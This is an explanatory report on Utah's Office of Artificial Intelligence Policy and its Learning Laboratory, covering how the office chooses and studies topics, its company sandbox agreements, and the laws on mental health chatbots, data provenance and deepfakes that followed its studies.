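# Utah's Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory: how the state studies AI before writing rules

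## What the Learning Laboratory is and what the law asks of it

The Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory is a research program run by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ("the office"), a small unit of the state's Department of Commerce. The office picks a few subjects in which artificial intelligence (AI) raises legal questions, such as chatbots that offer mental health support. It studies each subject with the people affected and recommends laws to the state legislature. It can also let a company try out an AI product under state supervision when an existing rule stands in the way. In a report for The Salt Lake Tribune, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, Banta (2026) called this a "learn-as-it-goes approach" to regulation.

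The program is based on the idea that a state should find out how people use a technology before it writes rules for it. Utah followed this order only in part, because the law that created the program also put some AI rules into force immediately.

### Origins

In June 2023, State Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss assembled a task force on AI. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that its members were legislative leaders, AI entrepreneurs, academic researchers and executive branch officials, including Margaret Busse, executive director of the Department of Commerce. The group talked with AI experts from Utah and elsewhere and settled on three goals: foster innovation, protect citizens, and observe and learn.

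Cullimore and Moss then sponsored Senate Bill 149. Its text became public on 25 January 2024, and Governor Spencer Cox signed it on 13 March, according to the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). The law took effect on 1 May. The office began work that month and opened to the public on 8 July, according to StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab*.

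At the opening, Cox gave two reasons for a standing office. People had needed more than a decade to recognize the harms of social media, and Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, which is little time to write rules for something that changes monthly. An office that works all year can bring proposals to lawmakers before each regular or special session. Cox also called the model unique in the country and maybe in the world, but Government Technology's *Utah Launches Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* described it as part of a wider trend of governments setting up test environments for AI, such as Georgia's innovation lab and a policy lab in New York City's public schools.

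### The office and its staff

The Department of Commerce was a practical place for the laboratory because it licenses many of the professions whose work AI products now imitate, including mental health therapy, and its Division of Consumer Protection polices deceptive business practices. When an AI company has a legal problem in Utah, the regulator involved is often in the same department.

The department's executive director appoints the head of the office. As of September 2026, Zach Boyd has held the post since the launch. He is a mathematician on long-term leave from Brigham Young University who has researched machine learning and the mathematical modeling of social questions. The team had five members in August 2024, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presented its plans to legislators in *SB 149 & the 2024 Learning Agenda* (2024). Boyd's four colleagues were a second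 mathematical modeler, a lawyer with 20 years' experience drafting technology legislation, the founder of a technology start-up, and a head of outreach who had worked in finance and at the State Department.

The team has since grown to nine, including a legal intern, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Meet the Staff* page. The seven published staff biographies describe training in mathematics, law, business and public policy. None mentions clinical training, although the company trials are concentrated in health care. The office turns to outside clinicians for medical judgment.

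### Four purposes in law, three aims in speeches

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the chapter of state law that governs the program, gives the Learning Laboratory four purposes. In plain words, they are to:

- study the risks, benefits, effects and policy implications of AI, so that the state can regulate it with better information;
- encourage the responsible deployment of AI in Utah;
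- work out, together with AI companies, whether current and proposed regulation is effective and workable;
- produce findings and recommend laws and rules.

Until 2026 the second item was to encourage the "development" of AI. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, replaced that word with "responsible deployment". The new wording is closer to the office's daily work, since a Utah clinic can deploy a system that engineers built in another state. The law also changed who counts as a participant in company trials, what the trial agreements must contain, and what applicants must show to enter. Applicants once had to show that they could responsibly "develop and test" their technology, and must now show that they can also put it into practice and use it or supervise its use. The chapter does not define "responsible", so the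 office has to decide case by case what it means.

Three of the laboratory's four purposes are research, and the fourth is promotion. Even after the amendment, it must both encourage the use of AI and report on whether that use does harm. This tension need not bias its findings, but it is a reason to look at who else checks them.

Officials usually describe the mission through the task force's three goals instead. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains these goals on its home page. "Observe and learn" means researching how people use AI and where it goes wrong, and publishing the results. "Protect the public" means limits, safeguards and disclosures for the companies in the office's program. "Foster innovation" means letting a company settle openly with the state whether an old rule forbids a new product.

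The two lists differ slightly, because protecting the public is not one of the Learning Laboratory's four statutory purposes. The law covers it indirectly, through the study of risks and the conditions that the office must attach to company trials. The order of the three aims has also changed. When Busse listed them at the launch, in KSL's *'Trust in technology'* (2024), innovation came first and learning last. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* page, which carries the 2026 agenda, puts learning first, on the ground that the state "cannot regulate what we do not yet understand". The order matters little, since nearly the same sentence appeared in the slides of August 2024.

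### Two activities and their confusing names

One of the office's two functions is the topic study. The office draws up a learning agenda, a short list of AI topics for a given period, and then brings together academics, business leaders and advocates for the public to work out policy proposals. Boyd told KSL that the topics should merit "sustained scrutiny" by the state.

The other activity is the supervised company trial. It usually rests on a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract that lets a named party use AI despite a state law or rule that might impede it, with set limits and safeguards. Boyd said at the launch that a new use of AI may be illegal under a law from 50 years ago, or its legal position may be unclear. A trial allows the use temporarily while the state collects data, which lawmakers can then use to write a permanent rule. Since May 2026, the office has also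 been able to sign joint interpretation agreements, which state how an existing law applies to a product without waiving that law.

A study can run without any trial, and a company can seek a trial for a product unrelated to the current agenda. The office has changed its terms for the two activities over time, which can easily confuse someone reading several of its documents.

The August 2024 slides, under the heading "Two Distinct Processes", used "Learning Lab" only for the topic studies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) kept that division, listing the survey and focus groups on mental health under the Learning Laboratory and the agreement with ElizaChat, a company with a mental health chatbot, under regulatory mitigation. By 2026, the office was using the name for the supervised trials instead. Its *Understanding Utah’s AI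 Sandbox* page introduces the sandbox, the everyday name for these trials, with the sentence "Its legal name is the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory."

The statute partly supports both versions. Under the 2024 text, only those the office had accepted into the Learning Laboratory could apply for regulatory mitigation, so trials took place inside the program. The current text still treats signing an agreement as a way of participating in the Learning Laboratory. But the Legislature defined the Learning Laboratory as an "analysis and research program", put the agreements in a separate part of the chapter, and did not use the word "sandbox". The website therefore leaves out the research when it equates the Learning Laboratory with the sandbox. The clearest usage follows the statute, with "Learning Laboratory" meaning the research program as a whole and "AI sandbox" meaning the supervised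 company trials within it.

### What the office cannot do

The office can recommend laws but cannot pass them, and legislators are free to ignore what it reports. Before 30 November each year, it must report to the Business and Labor Interim Committee, a joint committee of legislators. The report covers the proposed learning agenda, the program's findings and outcomes, the agreements the office has signed, and the legislation it recommends.

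At a hearing in September 2026, for example, Boyd told the committee that the office saw no need for a state plan against human extinction from AI, KSL reported in *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* Boyd suggested that lawmakers consider making companies report what their systems can do, and protecting whistleblowers. One representative thought the office was too relaxed about the danger, while Senator Dan McCay doubted that government involvement would improve matters. It is up to the Legislature to choose between these positions.

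The office's other powers are also narrow. It can issue administrative rules only for running its own program, such as rules on what participants must report. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign off on any company trial, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office cannot rewrite another agency's rule. An agreement adjusts how the rule applies to one party for a limited time, after which the old rule applies again unless the Legislature or the agency changes it.

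### Rules that did not wait for study

Senate Bill 149, enacted as the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), set up a research program and also contained rules on generative AI, meaning systems that produce human-like text, sound or images. The rules took effect on 1 May 2024, the day the office was legally created and before it had studied anything.

Some of these rules covered liability. A business that breaks consumer protection law cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI system made the false statement or did the forbidden act. A person who commits a crime with the help of generative AI, or deliberately prompts it to commit one, can be guilty of that crime.

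Others required disclosure. A business that used generative AI in dealings covered by the state's consumer protection laws had to say so if the other person asked. People in occupations that require a license or certification from the Department of Commerce had to tell clients without being asked, either aloud at the start of a conversation or in an electronic message before a written exchange. The Division of Consumer Protection, which enforces these duties, could fine a violator up to $2,500 for each breach.

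The office called all this "A Light Regulatory Approach" in its slides, and the label is mostly fair. The liability rules mainly clarified that existing law still applies when a business communicates through AI, and a legislature could decide that without a research program. The disclosure duties were new, and lawmakers revised them within a year. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), a business must answer a consumer's question about AI only if the question is clear and unambiguous. Licensed professionals must disclose AI use unprompted only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that collect health or financial data or give personal advice on medical, legal, financial or mental health matters. The 2025 law also added a safe harbor under which the state will not take action over a missing disclosure if the AI system clearly identifies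 itself as AI at the outset and throughout the interaction.

In its list of laws it has supported, the office describes the 2025 law as an extension of Senate Bill 149. *Chatbots in Check*, a report by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the 2025 law narrowed the disclosure duties, and the texts of the two laws support this. Lawmakers thus soon cut back the one part of the 2024 package that placed a new duty on businesses. This is some evidence for studying AI before writing rules, but it is weak evidence for the Learning Laboratory itself, because the office doesn't cite any of its own findings as the reason for the change.

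### An expiry date in 2027

The Legislature created the program on a trial basis. Senate Bill 149 set the governing chapter to expire on 1 May 2025, a year after it took effect. Two 2025 laws moved the date to 1 July 2027. One was the consumer protection amendments, and the other was the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), a short bill solely for that purpose.

The 2026 amendments rewrote much of the chapter but did not change that expiry date. In April 2026 the Utah Legislature's research staff listed the chapter in the *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026) among the provisions that lapse without a review, so no committee has to examine how the program has done before it ends. By early December 2026 the Legislature had not extended the chapter further, and no bill to do so had become public.

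Unless lawmakers act, the office, the Learning Laboratory and the power to sign trial agreements end on 1 July 2027. The disclosure and liability rules for businesses would survive, because the 2025 law moved them into a separate chapter, and the Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) set no end date for that chapter. However, as enacted in 2025, the surviving chapter takes its definition of AI technology from the chapter due to expire. The last regular session before the deadline opens in January 2027.

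## How topics are chosen, studied and reported

A study begins when the office puts a topic on its learning agenda. By law the office must set an agenda "periodically", but the Legislature did not specify a schedule, a number of topics or criteria for choosing them, so the office devised its own procedure. It explained the procedure to legislators in 2024, during its first study, which was on AI in mental health. Most of the public detail about the procedure dates from then.

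### Choosing a topic

The office's slides of August 2024, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *August Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing* (2024), list four criteria. The office did not explain what each one excludes, but most of it follows from the wording:

- The topic must be a substantive AI issue. Problems in which AI plays only a small part, such as a billing dispute that happens to go through a chatbot, do not qualify.
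- It must have a local impact in Utah. This excludes questions that mainly concern other places or that only the federal government can settle, such as export controls on computer chips.
- Its size and scope must suit the laboratory's resources. A study of AI's effect on all employment would be too large.
- There must be a realistic probability of regulatory or legislative action. A serious problem fails this test if lawmakers and agencies are unlikely to do anything about it.

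When the office applied the criteria to mental health, it replaced one criterion, the likelihood of action, with "Significant Stakeholder Support", because families worry about mental health and about things that may worsen it, such as social media. The two often go together, but an agency can also fix a technical rule that few people care about. At the launch, Busse gave further reasons for choosing the topic: mental health problems are common in Utah, help is scarce, and the topic covers several AI issues. KUER's *Utah’s new Office of Artificial Intelligence will first focus on mental health* (2024) reported that Busse had a long list of other possible topics, including AI in K-12 schools.

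The limit on size reflects the office's small staff, which was five full-time people in January 2026, according to the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026). The office took on one topic in 2024 and one in 2025, but its 2026 agenda has three large ones: health care, liability, and AI agents that act on a user's behalf. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agenda page, *Utah Studies AI Before Regulating It*, calls liability "the question underneath every other AI question", which is hard to reconcile with a requirement that topics be manageable in size. The page describes the agenda as topics on which the technology is moving faster than the law and does not repeat the four criteria, so the office may no longer apply the 2024 list strictly.

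The public can also suggest topics. *Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls for public suggestions* (2024) announced a November 2024 survey about the office's next agenda. Respondents could pick from five topics (liability and safe harbors, privacy, health care, education, and deepfakes) or write in another. The five topics were close to the ideas for 2025 that the office gave legislators in its 2024 year-end report, so the survey was better suited to ranking the office's own ideas than to finding new ones. Deepfakes became part of the 2025 study, and health care and liability are on the 2026 agenda. The office has not yet done a separate study of education or privacy.

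The requirement that action be likely is the easiest criterion to object to. It keeps a small office from writing reports that nobody uses, but it also makes the office's research depend on current politics. For example, Representative Doug Fiefia's 2026 bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, died in the Utah Senate after the White House objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Applied strictly, the criterion would then have ruled out studying frontier AI. But Fiefia later unseated a sitting senator and will join the Senate, so the odds of action may have changed.

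The office does comment on subjects outside its agenda. At a hearing in September 2026, for example, Boyd made suggestions about company reporting and whistleblowers that did not come from a learning-agenda study.

### Consulting the people affected

When the office sets an agenda, it may, but does not have to, consult people from state agencies, other public bodies, relevant industries, Utah's academic institutions and other organizations with relevant knowledge. If it does, it must consider each person's knowledge of AI technology, expertise in AI policy and relevant experience. Lawmakers added that duty in 2026 to the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024), which had no such list. The factors favor experts, so a parent whose child had used a harmful chatbot would have to qualify through "relevant experience".

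Under Utah law, the office can choose a topic alone, but it "shall" consult businesses and other stakeholders in the state about potential regulatory proposals. Businesses are the only group this provision names. On its web page, the office overstates its duty, writing that the law "directs" it to consult others when it sets the agenda.

For the first study the office went well beyond the legal minimum. Its August 2024 slides set out a "60-Day Policy Process" with four groups:

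| Group | Size | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Policy panel, or "core workgroup" | 8 to 10 | Academics and practitioners in behavioral health; payers, such as insurers, and care networks |
| Stakeholder panel | 50 to 100 | Licensed professionals, AI experts, parents and schools, advocates |
| Open panel | Open to anyone | People who responded by email, through a web form or at public venues |
| Experts panel | No figure given | Well-known experts in AI, behavioral health and other fields |

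The plan was to generate ideas, test them in workshops and focus groups, run a survey, rank the ideas by priority and draft proposals. The office would then finalize its recommendations for a panel of legislators, who would also give their views periodically during the process. The mix of group sizes makes sense because ten people can work on a draft together, while a hundred are more likely to notice where it would fail in a clinic or a school. The open channel can reach people the office did not think to invite.

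The experts panel was a weaker check than its membership suggests. The office labeled it "Recognizable Names" and said its members could act as "third-party validators of our approach", a role that involves lending a proposal credibility rather than looking for reasons to reject it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described the process in its slides *Generative AI in Mental Health*, dated 16 October 2024. It started on 1 July and spoke with "hundreds of stakeholders", including practitioners, the state's health department, health care systems and academics. It also reviewed the scientific literature, consulted selected experts and stakeholders again as it refined its recommendations, and held a public input session. The study took 107 days, so it met the planned 60 days only if the count began around the August briefing.

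The office said the objective of this process was "broad understanding and stakeholder buy-in". Buy-in helps a bill pass, but seeking it also gives the office a reason to drop divisive ideas, and agreement among those consulted is not evidence that a rule will work.

In its *Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing* (2024), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy updated legislators on the study before the October recommendations and invited them to take part or send people with an interest in the topic. Boyd described a similar practice in KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026), in which a small working group meets before, midway through and after the office's preparation of each policy recommendation. The Legislature also has an AI working group that talks with the office regularly.

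In Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*, Boyd advised other states to include political actors from the start. He also said it had been "shockingly easy" to gather advice, which saves Utah the cost of hiring outside experts. However, the people most willing to give free advice often have a stake in the result.

### From formal participants to open contact

Under the 2024 law, the office could invite people or organizations to join the Learning Laboratory as participants, or accept their applications. In choosing participants, it had to consider how relevant and useful their technology was to the learning agenda, how much they knew about the topic, and any other factors it found relevant. It then had to work with them to set benchmarks and assess the outcomes of their participation.

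Applicants applied during an "open call period", which the office could set, end and reset, according to the Utah Administrative Code's *Definitions* (2024). Under the code's *Program Application Procedures* (2024), they could ask for a meeting before applying, and they joined only once the office sent an official note of acceptance. The office could also accept, without an application, someone it had invited. The code's *Learning Laboratory Criteria* (2024) allowed the office to consider an applicant's connection to Utah and any history of legal violations, and to refuse or remove anyone for any lawful reason. At the launch, the state called on businesses, academic institutions and others with expertise to apply, Government Technology reported.

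A 2026 law, House Bill 320, removed the program's invitations, applications, selection factors and benchmark requirement. It also repealed the Utah Code section *Participation in Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory*, which had required participants to immediately report any incident involving consumer harm, a privacy breach or unauthorized use of data.

A company that wants relief from a rule, or a clear reading of one, now seeks an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Anyone else can contact the office, which invites visitors to its home page to ask questions, comment on policy or find out how to join a focus group. The office still issues formal calls for some purposes. Its *Call for Reviewers* (2026) sought health professionals to review proposals for company trials, but they have no role in choosing topics.

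The new system is simpler. A company no longer has to join the laboratory before applying for relief, and a professor or patient can contribute without a note of acceptance. The old selection factors also constrained the office very little, since it could refuse anyone for any lawful reason.

But the change had drawbacks. The law no longer links the choice of companies to the learning agenda, so the trials can drift away from the topics under study. It also no longer includes a general duty to set benchmarks and assess outcomes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that it and the relevant regulator now approve benchmarks before they sign an agreement, and that it publishes them. This practice is useful, but the statute does not require it, and it covers only company trials. Prompt reporting of incidents now depends on each agreement. The law also no longer offers a defined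 role to university laboratories or patient groups that want to take part in a study without seeking relief from any rule.

### Companies and other voices

Companies have the most to gain from working with the office, because they can get both legal relief and influence over future rules. At the launch, Dave Barney, the head of ElizaChat, said that the more his company told and showed the state, "the better opportunity we have to shape policy" (TechBuzz News, 2024). Barney meant this as praise, and said that as a father he wanted AI therapy for children done properly. Still, few patients or parents have as strong a reason to spend time on state policymaking.

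Outside critics have written more about company trials than about how the office picks topics and advisers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that largely favors the program, warns in *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) that agreements with individual companies risk "preferential treatment". The news site PYMNTS reported critics' concern that political pressure from industry could weaken a federal sandbox. A state office such as Utah's can come under the same pressure.

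At the Utah Solutions Forum, a citizens' assembly of 40 Utahns in September 2026, one suggestion for politicians dealing with AI was "Learn from experts, not from lobbyists." Three of the assembly's ten recommendations were for the state's leaders to engage with the public more diligently. These comments were about politicians in general, not the office specifically.

The office accepts that an agenda set only by officials would "only teach us what we already believe". To avoid this, it says on its policy page that it seeks the views of community members, researchers, lawyers and companies on every topic, and that contributors need no company, law degree or prepared position. This is a reasonable aim, but outsiders can't check whether the office meets it without knowing who took part in each study and what they asked for. The page lists only the categories of contributor.

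The plan for the 2024 study set aside places in the core workgroup for practitioners and payers, but none for AI companies, patients or parents. Parents and advocates belonged to the larger stakeholder panel. The plan gives no sign that AI companies dominated the study, though practitioners and payers had interests of their own. A therapist, for example, may lose clients to a chatbot.

### No action by default

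In its October 2024 slides, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described three steps for responding to a problem. By default, it observes and learns, which it equated with "no action". Next it considers clarifying existing law, until the issues are "well defined and understood". It considers new legislation only after that, ideally as the result of a learning agenda. The office argued that this order balances stability with adaptation.

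The office's recent work includes some of the lower steps. Boyd told legislators in September 2026 that the office was "just watching" the risk of human extinction from AI, KSL reported. In its health care study, the office is identifying which existing rules cover clinical AI and where a written interpretation from the state could settle a doubt faster than a new law. It can take this middle step formally through joint interpretation agreements.

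The ladder's default of no action fits awkwardly with the office's preference for topics on which action is likely. Both of the office's completed studies, on mental health and on data provenance (how people can tell where online content came from), helped inform new laws. The default therefore seems to matter most for subjects that never reach the agenda.

Waiting is also risky, as Boyd has acknowledged. He told Government Technology that society came to regret leaving social media largely unregulated, because it is now so widespread that it is hard to regulate. The same could happen with an AI product that the state only watches. The ladder has no fixed trigger for moving up a step, such as a number of reported harms or a review date, so the office has to judge when to move.

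### The annual report

The report due before 30 November each year gives lawmakers a chance to question that judgment. It must contain the proposed agenda, the laboratory's findings, the signed agreements (a requirement added by House Bill 320) and any recommended laws. The deadline falls weeks before the regular session opens in January, so legislators have some time to turn a recommendation into a bill.

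The 2024 report was a set of slides listing the year's work, the problems found in mental health, three groups of proposals and some ideas for the next agenda. The office presented its 2025 report on 16 September of that year. According to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes Business and Labor Interim Committee* (2025), Boyd described the laboratory's research and findings, and he and Busse answered questions. The committee did not vote on the report, though at the same meeting it voted 13 to 0 to approve another state office's list of professional licensing reviews. The law requires the AI office to submit only a "proposed" agenda and does not require the committee to approve it.

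Because the report is public, it is the main outside check on the choice of topics, but the office does not have to list the topics it rejected, give its reasons or record disagreements among the people it consulted. If the office drops a topic because legislation looks unlikely, the legislators who could change that may never learn that the office considered it.

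## What the studies have produced: mental health chatbots, deepfakes and the 2026 topics

The office has completed two studies, and a new state law followed each. The mental health study has the fuller public record, so readers can compare what the office proposed with what the Legislature enacted. The office's website summarizes the data provenance study's questions in more detail than its answers.

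### The 2024 study of mental health

Mental health chatbots were already on the market in 2024, but their legal position was unclear. Boyd pointed out in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare* that diagnosing depression requires a license in Utah, so a company whose chatbot diagnosed it was quite possibly breaking the law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed other uses in its October 2024 slides, including exercises between therapy sessions, a "therapist in your pocket" for the general public, and help for overloaded crisis lines in deciding whom to answer first.

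The office surveyed licensed professionals about AI in behavioral health. In a 2024 briefing to legislators, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave four results:

- 16% used AI tools in their practice.
- 6% recommended AI tools to clients.
- 15% had clients who reported using AI tools for mental health.
- 5% had clients who reported harm from such tools.

The office gave no sample size, response rate or method in the briefing or its year-end report, so it is hard to know how well the figures describe Utah's therapists. The 5% who had heard of harm are a share of professionals, not of clients. If they were all among the 15% with clients using AI, about a third of that group had heard of harm. The survey could not reach chatbot users who had no therapist, though many of the products were meant for them. In the year-end report, the office put the 5% figure under the heading "Rising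 Consumer Harm", but a single survey can't show a rise.

The October slides listed five possible benefits and five possible harms. The benefits were earlier help, contact with a human therapist at the right time, better use of AI in mental health, lower cost and waste, and greater efficiency and accuracy. The harms were that users might follow bad advice or lose contact with human therapists, and that companies might design their products to hold users' attention, as social media companies do, misuse users' data, or violate their privacy. Improving a chatbot's advice would not fix the last three harms, which come from how companies make money and handle data.

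The office also reviewed the scientific literature and found that some AI tools were safe and effective and others were not. It concluded that the state should require evidence of safety and efficacy "comparable to other devices". Boyd had similarly told Fierce Healthcare that the state was not ready to authorize these tools in regulated professions without clinical evidence that they work.

### Three models for regulating a therapy chatbot

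Utah had no category for software that does a therapist's work, so the office looked at three existing systems that it might borrow from:

- **License it like a human.** A therapist earns a degree, practices under supervision, follows professional rules and stays within the scope of a license.
- **Approve it like a medical device.** Regulators sort devices into three levels of risk, set minimum hurdles for safety and efficacy, sometimes require clinical trials, and keep monitoring a device after it goes on sale.
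- **Manage it like software.** Developers follow best practices, test how the system copes with ordinary and hostile users, track bugs, monitor performance and adopt their own codes of ethics.

Each model fits chatbots only partly. A chatbot cannot earn a degree, and an update can change its behavior overnight. Device approval tests whether a product works but suits products that change slowly. Software practices keep up with updates but are largely voluntary.

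By October the office had rejected licensing chatbots directly, because it saw "numerous obstacles" to doing so. It had also rejected banning the more ambitious ones, because it thought a ban would stifle innovation and so might harm consumers. It proposed instead that developers owe their customers a duty of care and get some legal protection if they follow clinical and software safety practices.

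### From the proposals to House Bill 452

The October proposals covered consumer protections, rules for licensed clinicians, and safety standards with a safe harbor for developers. Moss and Cullimore, who had sponsored the law that created the office, then sponsored House Bill 452. The bill dates from 10 February 2025 and became law on 25 March, according to *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. It took effect on 7 May.

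The law imposes some duties on every supplier of a mental health chatbot. Its other safeguards are optional, but meeting them gives a supplier an affirmative defense. A supplier accused of breaking certain licensing rules can escape liability by proving that it met those safeguards. The table compares the proposals with the text that the Utah Legislature enacted.

| October 2024 proposal | House Bill 452 | Outcome |
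|---|---|---|
| Ban the sale of transcripts, client data and metadata | Bans selling or sharing users' messages and identifiable health information, with exceptions for some health information; does not name metadata | Mostly kept, and extended to sharing |
| Restrict advertising to avoid endorsements and conflicts of interest | Allows ads in a conversation if the chatbot labels them and discloses sponsors; bans using messages to target ads for other products | Kept in part |
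| Put well-being ahead of engagement | Condition of the defense | Weakened |
| Disclose abilities, limits and intended use | Every chatbot must disclose that it is AI; the rest is a condition of the defense | Weakened |
| Clarify how clinicians may use AI | No provision | Left to guidance |
| Duty of care for developers whose chatbots do the work of licensed professionals | No provision | Dropped |
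| Safe harbor from unlicensed practice laws and certain negligence claims | Defense covers licensing violations only | Narrowed |
| Clinical best practices and monitoring of bad outcomes | Conditions of the defense | Kept as conditions |
| Human oversight until safety is established | Therapists must be involved in development and review, as a condition of the defense | Weakened |
| Third-party safety audit | Regular objective reviews, which "may include internal or external audits", as a condition of the defense | Weakened |

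The ban on selling data is the study's clearest success. It applies to every supplier, and the Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation. The exceptions let a supplier share health information with a care provider if the user consents, with a health plan if the user requests it, or with a contractor that the chatbot needs to work.

The most important omission was the duty of care, a statutory requirement that developers take reasonable care of their customers. Such a duty is the usual starting point for a negligence claim. Under the October plan, developers would have accepted it in exchange for protection from some negligence claims. The Legislature enacted neither the duty nor the protection, so an injured user still has to rely on general negligence law, whose application to chatbots is uncertain.

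KUER's *In its first year of work, Utah’s AI office laid out mental* (2025) made the safety rules sound stricter than they are. It reported that a mental health chatbot cannot pose a greater risk than a human therapist and that therapists must be involved in its development. Both conditions apply only to a supplier that wants to use the defense. That supplier must also write a policy covering these and other safeguards, file it with the state, follow it, and document the chatbot's training data and underlying AI models. The law does not require any supplier to prove that its chatbot works before selling it, which is what the office had concluded from the literature.

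The law also leaves out some products that people use for emotional support. It covers a chatbot only if its conversations resemble those with a therapist and the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. Someone who confides in a general-purpose assistant may have no protection under the law. The office's example of serious harm in the year-end report was a suicide tied to Character AI, a service known for companion characters rather than therapy.

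There is good evidence that the office's proposals shaped the law. They came four months before the bill and match much of it, and the office told legislators in its year-end report that it was already working on the wording. The Future of Privacy Forum also concluded that the office's consultations and its agreement with ElizaChat helped shape the law. The survey's influence is harder to establish. The office cited the 5% figure in arguing for the proposals, but that figure does not show whether bad advice, advertising or misuse of data caused the harm.

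### Guidance for therapists

The office advised clinicians in *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025), a 54-page letter that Boyd and his colleague Alice Schwarze wrote for the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Commenters included the American Psychological Association and Utah's Behavioral Health Board. Boyd and Schwarze disclosed that they had used the AI systems Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude in preparing it.

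Much of the letter explains how AI tools fail. For example, a system trained on many records of women aged 20 to 40 with postnatal depression might suggest that diagnosis for a 28-year-old woman who has never been pregnant. If a therapist asks for a summary of a patient's relationship with a sister who does not exist, the tool may invent a relationship. The letter compares using generative AI to driving a car, because nobody can prepare for every accident and users need supervised practice.

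Because of these failures, the guidance recommends that therapists get informed consent, check how the company handles data, and review AI-generated text before putting it in a patient's record. If a patient uses a chatbot as part of treatment, the therapist should monitor the conversations, which may mean reading entire chat logs when the risk is medium or high. If the chatbot can't respond responsibly in an emergency, the therapist should avoid it or take precautions first. The guidance does not cover people who use a chatbot without a therapist.

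LaShawn Williams, a clinical social worker and president of the Mormon Mental Health Association, told KUER that the advice mirrored what providers already knew but was still welcome. According to the October slides, some therapists were avoiding AI because the ethical rules were uncertain, and an official statement of familiar principles could be useful to them.

### Data provenance and House Bill 276

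The 2025 study examined how an ordinary person can tell whether an image, voice or document is authentic. Provenance data is information about where content came from and how someone has changed it. Busse told KUER that the office was looking for ways to let honest users mark their content as authentic, because the technology for catching dishonest users was still in its early stages.

The main difficulty is that provenance data can get lost. Content credentials record how a file was made and edited. They are usually attached to the file as data, so a screenshot, which makes a new file, does not include them. A watermark is a signal in the image or sound itself, so it is more likely to survive, although editing can damage it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy confirms on its policy page that only some methods survive an ordinary screenshot, and warns that a state that mandates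 the wrong one "locks in a false sense of security". It does not name the methods that survived or describe how it assessed them.

House Bill 276 passed on 5 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Artificial Intelligence Modifications (HB 276)* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The provenance half of the law, set out in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), places duties on three kinds of company:

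- Large online platforms must detect provenance data that meets widely adopted standards and let users inspect it. They may not knowingly strip it out where keeping it is technically feasible.
- Providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users must put a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in the images, video and audio that those systems create, as far as this is feasible and reasonable.
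- Makers of cameras, phones and recorders must include a similar disclosure in what their devices capture, starting with devices produced for sale in Utah from 2028. They may let users turn it off.

These rules fit the office's warning. They refer to industry standards without requiring one technique, and they rely on hidden data, which fits the office's doubts about "a label nobody reads". They do not solve the screenshot problem, because the ban on stripping data applies only to platforms, not users. The law may also cover very few platforms. It counts a platform as large if it has more than two million monthly users, and it defines a user as a Utah resident, so the threshold, read literally, is more than half the state's population.

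The other half of the law concerns fake intimate images. An online service that generates them must first get the consent of the person depicted and keep a record of it for seven years. A person can sue if a service distributes their image without consent. Platforms must remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The 48-hour rule follows the federal Take It Down Act, although Utah Public Radio (2026) described Utah as moving ahead of federal regulators. The Utah law states that it does not expand the federal act's removal requirements. Utah mainly adds the right to sue and the duties on image-generating services.

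Victims may find it hard to use the right to sue. They must set out specific facts showing that the company does not qualify for a safe harbor, although the company may hold much of the evidence. If a court rejects their complaint for lack of such facts and their amended version also fails, they must pay the company's legal fees for contesting it.

Representative Ariel Defay, the bill's sponsor, said it came out of collaboration between the office and industry, including talks on preventing frivolous lawsuits (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). Her account supports the office's statement that its findings "helped inform" the law, but it does not show which findings mattered. The office's summary does not list proposals that could be compared with the law's text. The findings more plausibly influenced the provenance rules, which match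 the study's question, than the rules on intimate images.

### The companion chatbot bill

In 2025 the office also worked on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Its published agenda does not list them as a separate topic, but KSL's *Utah aims to be at forefront of AI technology* reported that Busse named them and deepfakes as the office's current work and told the audience to expect bills on both. KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026) reported that Fiefia had based a chatbot bill, House Bill 438, on the office's recommendations. The bill is therefore the best available evidence, though indirect, of what the office wanted.

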